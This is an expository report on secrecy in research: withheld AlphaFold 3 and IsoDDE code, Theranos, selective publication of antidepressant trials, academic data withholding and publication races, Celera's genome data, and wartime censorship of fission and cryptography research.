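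Patent counts are therefore a poor measure of progress. They leave out much of what companies know about manufacturing, and they include inventions nobody plans to use. In the 1994 survey, 97% of the drug laboratories said they patented products partly to stop rivals from patenting related inventions. Some companies surround a valuable invention with patents on possible substitutes, which they may never sell.

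### AlphaFold 3 and its successor

A company can keep its drug-design software in-house, as it can a manufacturing process, and sell only the drugs the software helps to make. In 2021, Google DeepMind nevertheless released the code for AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. Other researchers adapted it to design new proteins and studied where its predictions failed.

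DeepMind was less open with AlphaFold 3, which it developed with Isomorphic Labs, its drug-discovery spin-off. The new model also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and potential drugs. *Nature* published the paper on May 8, 2024, without the code or the weights. The paper did include pseudocode, which outlines the algorithms but can't be run. Scientists could use the model only through a website, which at first allowed ten predictions a day. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*, the site accepted only a fixed list of small molecules and prohibited commercial use. Meanwhile, Isomorphic was using AlphaFold 3 on its own drug projects and with pharmaceutical partners.

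*AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, 2024), a protest letter to *Nature*, objected that outsiders could not test one of the AlphaFold 3 paper's central claims, that the model works on new drug-like molecules. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The letter argued that this amount of disclosure would be appropriate for an announcement on a company website but not for a scientific paper. More than 1,050 scientists endorsed the letter.

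In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code and considers biosecurity, among other things, when deciding. Biosecurity does not explain this case well. John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly said that the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the small added risk. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* reports that DeepMind at first defended the website as a balance between access for researchers and its commercial interests.

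An editorial in *Nature* argued that journals should encourage companies to submit their work, because private money pays for most of the world's research and much of that research never reaches peer review. If the journal had required DeepMind to provide its code, the company might not have published there. Critics replied that *Nature* expects academics to provide their code and that exempting companies could lower standards for everyone.

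After more than 500 scientists had signed the letter, DeepMind and Isomorphic promised to release the model for academic use within six months. They published the code on November 11, 2024, according to *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024), a message to a software mailing list. Anyone could use the code non-commercially, but only academics could get the weights, and they had to apply. The protest probably caused the promise, which came very soon after it. The companies had already had a period of exclusive use, which may also have contributed to their decision.

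The claims in the 2024 AlphaFold 3 paper turned out to be broadly sound. Other groups have built similar models that come close to matching it, and Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* describes an open counterpart from 2025. Later tests also found that AlphaFold 3 can struggle with structures unlike those in its training data, as Isomorphic Labs (2026) acknowledges. Some of the hardest problems in drug discovery involve such structures, so readers who believed the 2024 paper could easily have overestimated how widely the advance applied.

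Isomorphic made that acknowledgement on February 10, 2026, when it announced a successor, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). It published benchmark results but not the method. On the hardest part of a test designed around unfamiliar structures, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3. On a set of new antibodies, it made highly accurate predictions 2.3 times as often. It also predicted how strongly drugs bind to their targets better than the standard physics-based methods, which are much slower and more expensive.

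Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reports that Isomorphic has no plans to reveal how its system, IsoDDE, works. The company said the published results cover only "a subset" of IsoDDE's abilities. Its president, Max Jaderberg, said it had also built other versions, including some for its partners, that use different sources of data. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the version with published test results is the best one.

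Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who is developing open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE a major advance but said "we know nothing of the details". Other specialists disagreed about what caused the improvement. Diego del Alamo, of the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried to get access to drug companies' private data on protein structures, which might account for some of it. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop the open model Boltz-2, doubted that private data had been essential, because his own team was making gains without it. If Corso is right, open projects may catch up, as they nearly did with AlphaFold 3, but if the improvement depended on private data, they may not be able to, even with good methods.

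Investors backed Isomorphic Labs despite the secrecy. Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) reported the new funding on May 12, three months after the announcement. Investors may have seen evidence that the public has not. Better predictions of structure also do not translate directly into new medicines. Writing about AlphaFold 3 in 2024, the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe said that a company cannot tell from a molecule's structure whether it will prove toxic or survive in the bloodstream.

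### Theranos and stealth research

Isomorphic at least published scores on tests that other researchers use, but Theranos, the blood-testing company, offered the public nothing comparable. John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford University, noted in *Stealth research* (2015) that *The Wall Street Journal*, *Fortune*, *Forbes* and other publications had all covered the company's technology. When he searched for Theranos in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers, on January 5, 2015, he found only two papers by its employees, neither related to the technology.

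Investors had by then valued Theranos at $9 billion, up from $200 million in 2007. *Sorry you asked?*, a history of the legal battles over gene patents, recounts how the company's decline began later in 2015, when the *Wall Street Journal* reporter John Carreyrou first reported its failings. By 2018 the company was worthless and had ceased to exist.

Major drug and biotechnology companies generally declined to invest in Theranos, as did most of the venture capital firms it approached. Most of its backers were wealthy individuals, such as the media owner Rupert Murdoch and the future education secretary Betsy DeVos. This fits Merton's view that scientists can evade scientific norms more easily when dealing with lay people. The specialists may have had other reasons not to invest, but an outsider who knew they had declined would have had better evidence about the technology than the press coverage.

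A company with a working product might also have published nothing, so Ioannidis's search did not show that Theranos was a fraud. In a later study, he and his colleagues examined 47 health start-ups that had reached valuations of more than $1 billion. According to MedTech Dive, 10 of the 18 that were still start-ups had no highly cited medical papers, and neither did 12 of the 29 that investors had "exited", usually through a sale or stock market listing. MedCity News (2019) reported that the first group had 34 highly cited papers and the second had 47, out of several hundred papers in all.

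Citations are a rough measure of evidence, because a sound paper may be too new or too specialised to attract many. Still, the study shows that thin publication records are common among highly valued health companies, including those that made their investors money. A thin record is therefore a weak sign of fraud, but a high valuation is no substitute for published evidence. *Voice is the New Blood* notes that digital health companies tend to have few clinical trials or regulatory filings, so hospitals that want to check their claims may have little besides published papers to examine.

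### Unpublished drug trials

Companies that want to sell a new drug in the United States have to disclose much more, though mainly to the regulator. They must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support their application, and specify in advance how they will analyse the data. They later submit the results, including the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses. The FDA's files therefore include unsuccessful trials as well as successful ones.

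Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used these files to check the medical journals. They collected FDA reviews of 74 placebo-controlled trials, with 12,564 patients in total, of 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. They got reviews of the four newest drugs from the FDA's website and reviews of the other eight from colleagues who had made freedom of information requests.

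The researchers then looked for a journal article on each trial. They searched databases and the reference lists of review articles, and contacted the manufacturers by telephone or email. If that failed, they sent a certified letter with a deadline for a reply. They matched articles to trials by details such as the drug, the doses, the number of patients and the principal investigator. Finally, they compared the FDA's verdict, which was based on the main outcome chosen before the trial, with the result the article presented most prominently.

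| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 published and unpublished trials (51%) positive. The unpublished trials involved 3,449 patients and were about as large as the published ones, so small size does not explain why they never appeared. Eleven articles contradicted the FDA by presenting a trial as positive when the drug had failed on the main outcome chosen in advance. Nine omitted that outcome, and the other two gave more prominence to a better result.

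Turner and colleagues also calculated how much better patients did on the drugs than on a placebo. They used effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely patients' scores vary. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the full FDA data, so the published literature inflated the benefit by 32%. It inflated the benefit of all 12 drugs, by between 11% and 69%.

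*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* also reports that, according to the FDA's data, the average effect was 0.37 in the published trials and 0.15 in the unpublished ones. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised the apparent effect from 0.31 to 0.37, and favourable reporting of the published ones raised it to 0.41. By this rough calculation, missing trials caused a little over half of the inflation. Secrecy at Theranos had hidden the absence of a benefit, but here the journals exaggerated a real one, since the drugs still did better than a placebo in the full data.

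Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. KFF Health News noted at the time, in *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*, that companies had no general duty to publish trials they had sent to the FDA. The editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine* said that his journal had tried since 2002 to publish more negative results and that a third of the trials it published in 2003 had them, but other journals may have had different policies.

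*Hiding negative trials by pooling them* re-examined the same 74 trials and found that 32 had no article of their own. Of these, 23 had appeared in articles that combined several trials, and nine had not appeared anywhere. The combined articles seldom helped readers, because most addressed a different question from the original trials, and only 5% reached a negative conclusion, always about safety. One trial of the antidepressant duloxetine appeared in 44 articles and another in 36. A search that checked only whether a trial's data had ever appeared in print would have missed most of the problem.

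Antidepressants may be an unusually bad case. Researchers who used similar methods on drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety also found biased reporting, but less of it.

### Trial registration and its limits

The main remedy is to make researchers register each trial in advance and name its main outcome, which also lets readers check whether that outcome has changed. The United States opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its members would publish only trials that had been registered in advance. The rule took effect in 2005, and registrations rose by 73% in five months. The rule works because a company has to decide whether to register a trial before it knows the results.

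The editors' rule could not make anyone publish a disappointing result. A 2007 law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, required the sponsors of many trials to register them and to post basic results on ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not a journal published those results.

To find out whether reporting had improved, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA files covered 30 trials with 13,747 patients, and the FDA had judged exactly half of the trials positive. Journals reported all 15 positive trials accurately, but only 7 of the other 15. Of the remaining eight, six had no publication, and two had appeared only in a combined article that made the drug look effective. Even so, the share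 of accurately reported negative trials had risen from 11% to 47%. (The 11% comes from a slightly revised count of the older trials.)

The effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, an inflation of 0.05 (about 21%), compared with 0.10 (about 32%) for the older drugs. The inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. With only four drugs, one company's habits can change the result considerably. Five of the six unpublished trials were of a single drug, vilazodone, and the two drugs approved in 2013 had no misreported trials.

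The list of trials in the 2022 paper also provides some evidence that registration leads to publication. Eight of the 30 trials have no registry number, including all six that were never published. All 22 registered trials were published in some form, though two appeared only in the misleading combined article. This does not prove that registration made the difference, since the unregistered trials may be older, from a time when companies published less. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major part in the improvement, but they acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought it about anyway.

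The rules have only partly worked, and one reason is weak enforcement. Companies and universities that fail to report results on time can face daily fines under the 2007 law. Turner and colleagues reported in 2022 that the government had not collected more than $5 billion in such fines, which they blamed on a lack of political will. The figure shows how rarely the government has punished late reporting, but not what share of trials have missing results. Many journals that officially support the editors' rule also fail to enforce it, and still publish trials that were registered late or not at all.

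Even full compliance would not remove the incentive to report selectively. Registries are separate from journals, so authors and editors can still favour positive results when they decide what to submit and accept. A doctor who reads the articles without checking the registry will still get the same distorted picture. Turner and colleagues recommend Registered Reports, a format in which a journal reviews a study's plan and provisionally decides whether to publish it before anyone has seen the results. More than 300 journals in various fields had adopted the format, at least as an option, by November 2021, but the major medical journals had been slow to do so.

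## Why do university researchers hold back data and findings?

University researchers hold back data and findings mainly so they can publish first, which helps them win grants and promotion. A dataset that could yield several papers is therefore most valuable to a laboratory while nobody else has it. Patents and industry sponsors add to the secrecy, but in surveys scientists mention them less often than competition with other academics.

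### What coming second costs

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how much credit a scientist loses by finishing second. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to deposit each structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive usually hides the structure for two to six months, until about when the paper appears. If two teams deposit the same structure before the archive releases either one, they must have done the work independently.

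Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. The losing team's paper was nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21% fewer citations, but it still got 44% of the two papers' combined citations.

Scientists expect to lose much more from being beaten to publication than the archive data show. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists about a hypothetical paper. On average, they expected a 27% chance of being beaten between submission and publication, and a 59% loss of citations if that happened. In the archive, the chance was about 3%. Structural biologists may therefore be more secretive than their own interests require. Most of them rarely or never circulate a paper before a journal publishes it. But the archive data cover only teams that had finished their work, and a team beaten at an earlier stage may lose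 more.

### How often scientists withhold

Blumenthal and colleagues (1997) sent a questionnaire to 3,394 life scientists at the 50 American universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research. Of the 2,167 who replied, 19.8% had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. This figure covers delays meant to allow time to apply for or negotiate a patent, protect a scientific lead, settle ownership disputes, or slow the spread of undesired results. In addition, 8.9% had refused to share results with other university scientists.

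Scientists who were commercialising their research had 3.15 times the odds of reporting that they had delayed publication. If 15% of other scientists had delayed publication, that would mean about 36% of those commercialising their research had done so. Scientists who had a research relationship with a company had only 1.34 times the odds of reporting a delay.

In 2000, Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed scientists about requests for data or materials from other researchers' published work. According to Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002), 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists replied. *Data-Sharing and Data-Withholding in the Genetics and the Life Sciences* (Campbell and Bendavid, 2003) reports that 47% of the geneticists who had made requests said a colleague had refused at least one in the previous three years. Colleagues refused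 only 10% of all requests, but at that rate a scientist who makes six unrelated requests has a 47% chance of at least one refusal.

Among geneticists, 28% said they had been unable to confirm published research because other researchers refused to share data, though only 12% admitted to refusing a request themselves. Of those who had deliberately withheld something, 80% said that providing it took too much effort, 64% said they were protecting a junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53% said they were protecting their own.

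Scientists are more secretive before publication than after it. American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* (2002) describes a survey of 1,820 geneticists, about 30% of whom had withheld unpublished results from other academics within three years. Of those who had, 75% said protecting their students' ability to publish was a very important reason, and only 21% said the same of agreements with industry sponsors. The concern about publishing had some basis, because 35% of those who had shared unpublished results said someone had then beaten them to publication. But 52% said sharing had led to collaborations and new publications.

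It is hard to tell whether withholding has become more common. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* reported a study in which 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists had withheld data. *Codifying Collegiality* attributes the same percentages to the 2000 survey, and a single survey can't show a trend.

Thursby and Jiang (2018), in *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results*, surveyed 7,103 academics in nine fields and found that in seven of them, most scientists disclosed results before publication. They did so to get feedback, credit and collaborators, though some left the crucial results out of their talks. *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines* tested behaviour directly by asking authors for the data behind their papers. The researchers got the data in 39.4% of cases, and authors declined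 in 19.4%. The success rate was 56% for newer papers but only 29% for older ones. Scientists may have become more open, but authors may also have lost old files.

Data withholding may be less of a problem in computer science than in the life sciences. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, a survey of trainees, concludes that the life sciences need to address withholding more than computer science or chemical engineering do. AI researchers also commonly post preprints, which let them establish that they were first without waiting for a journal, so the desire for credit encourages them to disclose early, at least once a paper is ready.

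### Competition also makes scientists rush

A scientist who fears a rival can keep quiet, publish sooner, or do both. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model the choice of how long to work on a project before publishing. If a scientist works for time m, the expected reward is

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂].

P is the project's potential, or the value of a perfect result, and Q(m) is the quality of the work, which improves with time but ever more slowly. π is the probability of finishing first, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the credit for finishing first and second. The first term discounts later rewards at rate r. Working longer raises Q but lowers π. Projects with high potential attract more rivals, so scientists spend less time on them, and the model predicts that the most important problems get the most hurried work.

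To test this, Hill and Stein used 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, each the first of its kind. They estimated a protein's potential by predicting its paper's citations from facts known beforehand, such as the species and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They measured competition by whether two teams had raced, and measured time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure. The quality score combined the sharpness of the data, the fit between data and model, and the number of implausible angles in the protein's backbone.

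Among ordinary university and company laboratories, about 6% of low-potential protein structures (the 10th percentile) were in races, compared with nearly 10% of high-potential ones (the 90th percentile). The high-potential structures took less time and were of lower quality. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, in case important proteins are harder to solve, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth.

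A better check uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to race. Their work on important proteins suffered less than other groups' work did, so difficulty does not explain the whole pattern. Hill and Stein also compared human proteins with those of other species, since human proteins attract more competition but are not more complex. They then asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told each one that a rival was likely or unlikely.

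| Comparison | Difference in time | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| High- and low-potential proteins, ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern in structural-genomics groups | Over 4 months shorter | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human and other proteins | About 2 months shorter | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
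| Imagined project with a likely or unlikely rival | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4% lower score for planned checks |

The second row is probably the best estimate of how competition affects important projects, though the time figures leave out the months spent growing crystals. The survey experiment gave broadly similar results in most of the other fields Hill and Stein tested, from cell biology to optics.

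Ordinary laboratories raced to solve protein structures but took an average of 1.7 years to deposit one. Structural-genomics groups took 0.6 years, partly because they seldom waited to write a paper, though their proteins were also somewhat simpler. Competition for credit can thus push scientists to complete important work faster, but they may still withhold the finished data until a manuscript is ready.

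The number of solved structures is therefore an imperfect measure of the field's progress, because it omits structures that teams have finished but not released and includes many that are less useful than they appear. By one common standard, about 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures were not sharp enough for designing drugs, although competition explains only part of this. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

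### The race for the human genome

Genome researchers tried to remove the advantage of holding data back. In February 1996, leaders of the publicly funded effort to read the human genome met in Bermuda and agreed to put their DNA sequences in public databases, preferably within 24 hours for any assembled stretch longer than 1,000 letters. These Bermuda Principles cut the delay before disclosure from months or years to about a day. Funders backed them, so a laboratory that shared its data did not have to worry that other publicly funded laboratories would withhold theirs. The Protein Data Bank had accepted disclosure at publication.

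The agreement did not bind companies. In 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines founded Celera, which planned to sequence the genome faster and sell access to the data. Celera could download the public project's data every day, but the public project could not use Celera's. Outsiders could follow the public project's progress through its database, but they relied largely on announcements to follow Celera's. In January 2000 Celera announced that it had sequence covering 90% of the genome, a figure that included the public data.

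Celera and the public Human Genome Project both published draft genomes in February 2001. *Science* let Celera keep its data on the company's own website instead of in the usual public database, and *Nature* later made a similar exception for AlphaFold 3. Academics could use Celera's data for free but could not redistribute it, and companies had to pay. The restrictions on each gene no longer mattered once the public project had sequenced it too, and by 2003 it had sequenced all of them.

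The economist Heidi Williams studied how Celera's restrictions on its gene data affected later research. In a 2013 paper, *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, she compared about 1,700 genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001 with genes that the public project sequenced over the same period. She counted later scientific papers on each gene and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test based on it. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by roughly 20% to 30%. The two groups of genes were similar beforehand on the measures she could observe, and research on a Celera gene increased after its restrictions ended, which makes it less likely that Celera's genes were just less interesting. Celera's genes still had not caught up by the end of the decade.

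Williams did not estimate whether Celera's entry was harmful overall. The public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera appeared, so the competition may have made many genes available sooner. In later work with Bhaven Sampat, she found that gene patents had no comparable effect on follow-on research, possibly because a patent makes its contents public, whereas Celera's contracts restricted access to the data.

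### Sponsors' contracts and companies' models

Companies that pay for university research often ask for time to file a patent before the results appear. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Secrecy and publication* notes that the NIH considers a delay of 30 to 60 days reasonable. In a 1994 survey it cites, 58% of 210 life science companies that sponsored research required more than six months. Campbell and Bendavid report that 20% of the academic-industry research relationships that the NIH reviewed allowed delays that long. An Australian biotechnology association told the Commission that waiting for a patent filing adds little delay, since journals are slow and keep manuscripts confidential anyway. That is plausible for a delay of two months, but less so for one of more than six.

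Some research contracts have let sponsors block publication. In the late 1980s, the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, paid Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper versions. She found them equivalent. Her contract required the company's consent to publish, and the company refused, saying the study was flawed. Dong withdrew the paper shortly before it was due to appear in January 1995, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published it in April 1997. Until then, the missing result made Synthroid look better than it was.

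A scientist's own financial stake seems to influence whether they withhold information more than who pays for the work does. American Scientist reports that 12% of geneticists with no industry ties usually or always held back unpublished information at professional conferences, compared with 15% of those whose research had industry support and 19% of those who stood to gain personally, for example by owning part of a company. Blumenthal and colleagues likewise found that withholding was more strongly linked to commercialising research than to industry relationships in general. However, scientists with valuable results may be more likely both to start companies and to have something worth hiding.

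AI academics often depend on companies for the models they study as well as for money. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry had built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Few universities can afford the computing power to train such models, so academics use companies' models on the companies' terms. In March 2023 OpenAI gave a few days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model that about a hundred papers relied on. After complaints, it kept the model available to researchers who applied. Without access, nobody could have repeated the experiments in those papers, even if the researchers had shared all their data and methods.

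Even without a contract clause, a company can discourage researchers from publishing. Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 that some researchers were afraid to test models for safety flaws or publish what they found, because the company might suspend their accounts or take legal action. Academics may also worry that a company with better models will take up their idea and finish first, which gives them a reason to hide early work from the companies whose models they need to complete it. Mathematicians have already quarrelled with AI companies over credit.

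## What has military secrecy hidden, and how was it found out?

Military secrecy has hidden atomic research, a breakthrough in cryptography, and a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Outsiders rarely worked these out themselves, and usually learned of them from spies, defectors, or a government that decided years later to publish.

A military research group mainly fears hostile states, not academic or commercial rivals, so it may never have a reason to publish. The law also forbids its researchers to discuss their work, so they cannot claim credit for it or, in some cases, admit that the project exists.

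### Classification, secret patents and open research

Governments keep research secret mainly by classifying it, which legally restricts it to people whom officials have vetted and who need it for their work. The United States has three levels of classification (confidential, secret and top secret), based on how much harm officials expect disclosure to do. Nuclear weapons are a special case. Since 1946, American law has treated information about them as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if no official has looked at it.

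The government can also keep private inventors' work secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can impose a secrecy order on a patent application if it believes disclosure would be "detrimental to national security". The patent office then withholds the patent, and the inventor may not reveal the invention until the government withdraws the order (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). An order lasts one year, but the office can renew it whenever an agency says the national interest still requires secrecy (Federal Register, 2025).

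Most secrecy orders get renewed. Patent office data from the Federation of American Scientists (2017) show 5,784 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2017. That year the office imposed 132 new orders and lifted only 28, or about one in 200 of those in force when the year began. Of the new orders, 39 covered inventions by private inventors in which the government had no property interest. The most recent figures come from a weaker source, a video transcript called *Your patent sucks*, which gives 6,543 orders in force and 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025. The total is plausible because it implies growth of roughly 100 orders a year, about the same as in fiscal 2017. Outsiders can therefore count these secret inventions, but the count doesn't show how important they are.

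University research is mostly exempt from military secrecy. In September 1985, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The White House acknowledged a widespread concern that efforts to keep technology from adversaries could also restrain the open exchange of basic science (Reagan Library, 1985). Under the directive, as summarized in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *National Security Decision Directive 189*, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify any research it needs to control. This spares scientists a vague middle category of unclassified work that is still unsafe to publish.

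*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article from the time, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum left a loophole through which the administration could still exert control. The directive does allow restrictions that other laws impose, such as export controls.

The directive, formally titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), covers only federally funded fundamental research. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research. An AI company that pays for its own work and keeps the results to itself falls outside the policy on both counts.

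### Nuclear fission

Physicists tried to keep fission secret before any government asked them to. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried since the early 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science and thought, correctly, that the chain reaction he then had in mind would not work.

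The danger became more concrete in early 1939, when physicists learned that uranium atoms could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms, a chain reaction might follow. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" In March, experiments at Columbia showed that splitting uranium did release neutrons. Fermi still favoured publication but agreed to follow the majority, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing their papers.

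Szilard and his friends then designed a scheme to preserve scientists' credit for their discoveries. Scientists would send their papers to journals as usual to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Physicists in Britain and at several American laboratories agreed to cooperate.

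Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Joliot believed in open science, and his team thought a bomb was many years away. They also feared that rivals would publish first and leave them struggling to raise money for nuclear power research. Finally, they thought the secret was already out, because a news release wrongly implied that a Washington laboratory had announced their main result. The Washington group had observed a different and harmless effect.

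On April 22, 1939, *Nature* published the French estimate that each split uranium nucleus released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look somewhat easier than it was. Scientists in Germany wrote to their government about uranium, and George Thomson decided to warn the British government. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences.

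Szilard kept withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on nuclear reactors, with a covering letter asking the editor not to print it until he telegraphed (Szilard, 1940). That spring, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Szilard wanted this kept secret too, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, a senior colleague, eventually asked Fermi not to publish.

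German scientists later measured carbon's neutron absorption themselves, wrongly concluded that it was too high, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, mainly blame the German failure on poor priorities and bad organisation, which a better figure for carbon wouldn't have fixed.

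American physicists finally set up a general system of review in 1940. Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, dates the proposal to April, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Journal editors sent papers they were unsure about publishing to the physicist Gregory Breit, who circulated them to a small committee and told the editors its decision. Breit planned to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. The system was voluntary, and it worked partly because the war had changed people's minds. German troops were overrunning France, and the physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

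Other physicists could detect the censorship from the missing papers. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, kept looking for new research on uranium. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign journals had stopped publishing their once regular articles on the subject. He concluded that the work had become secret and that other countries were building an atomic bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, to the official in charge of wartime science, Sergei Kaftanov, and to Stalin.

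Flerov was right that fission research had become secret, but he could not tell from the lack of publications how large the projects were. American censorship began in mid-1940, when the government had committed only $6,000 to uranium research. By November 1941 it had approved about $300,000, when a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million. Anyone who took the missing papers in 1940 as evidence of a huge American bomb project would have been at least a year too early. Smyth also reports that most American physicists had moved to various kinds of war work, so many had stopped writing papers for the committee to review.

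It isn't clear how much Flerov's letters mattered. Kaftanov later remembered them as an essential reason for the Soviet decision to build a bomb, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that Stalin may never have seen the one addressed to him. The Soviet Union also had spies. Soviet officials had assumed that a fission weapon was a distant prospect until secret reports reached them after the German invasion of June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*. Even then, Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British and Americans wanted to lure the Soviet Union into a costly dead end, according to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*.

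Kovalchuk and colleagues date the first intelligence reports on the Western work to the autumn of 1941 and the order to resume Soviet uranium research to September 28, 1942. The Soviet leadership therefore had no evidence of the work for about a year, then took about another year to decide how to respond. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that espionage then shortened the Soviet project by about a year.

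The Americans made a similar mistake about the Soviet Union. In July 1949 American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949, and American aircraft detected the radioactive debris. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* notes that the test surprised even people whose forecasts had been roughly right. Some of the evidence had been public all along. Time magazine reported that a later study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, found that the Soviet Union had started atomic work at about the same time as the United States. RAND's researchers got most of their information from Soviet scientific journals in the Library of Congress, which hardly anyone had consulted.

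### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, perhaps by sending a courier. Public-key cryptography removes that step. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps a second key that decodes it. In the best-known version, the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers. Multiplying the primes is easy, but finding them from their product takes far too long to be practical.

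Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in 1977 with a version based on prime numbers, called RSA after their initials. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had already discovered public-key cryptography in secret. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* describes a classified paper in which James Ellis proved that such a system was possible in principle, and the practical methods that Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson later developed.

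| Idea | At GCHQ | In public | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding without a shared secret key is possible | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| Method based on prime numbers (RSA) | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
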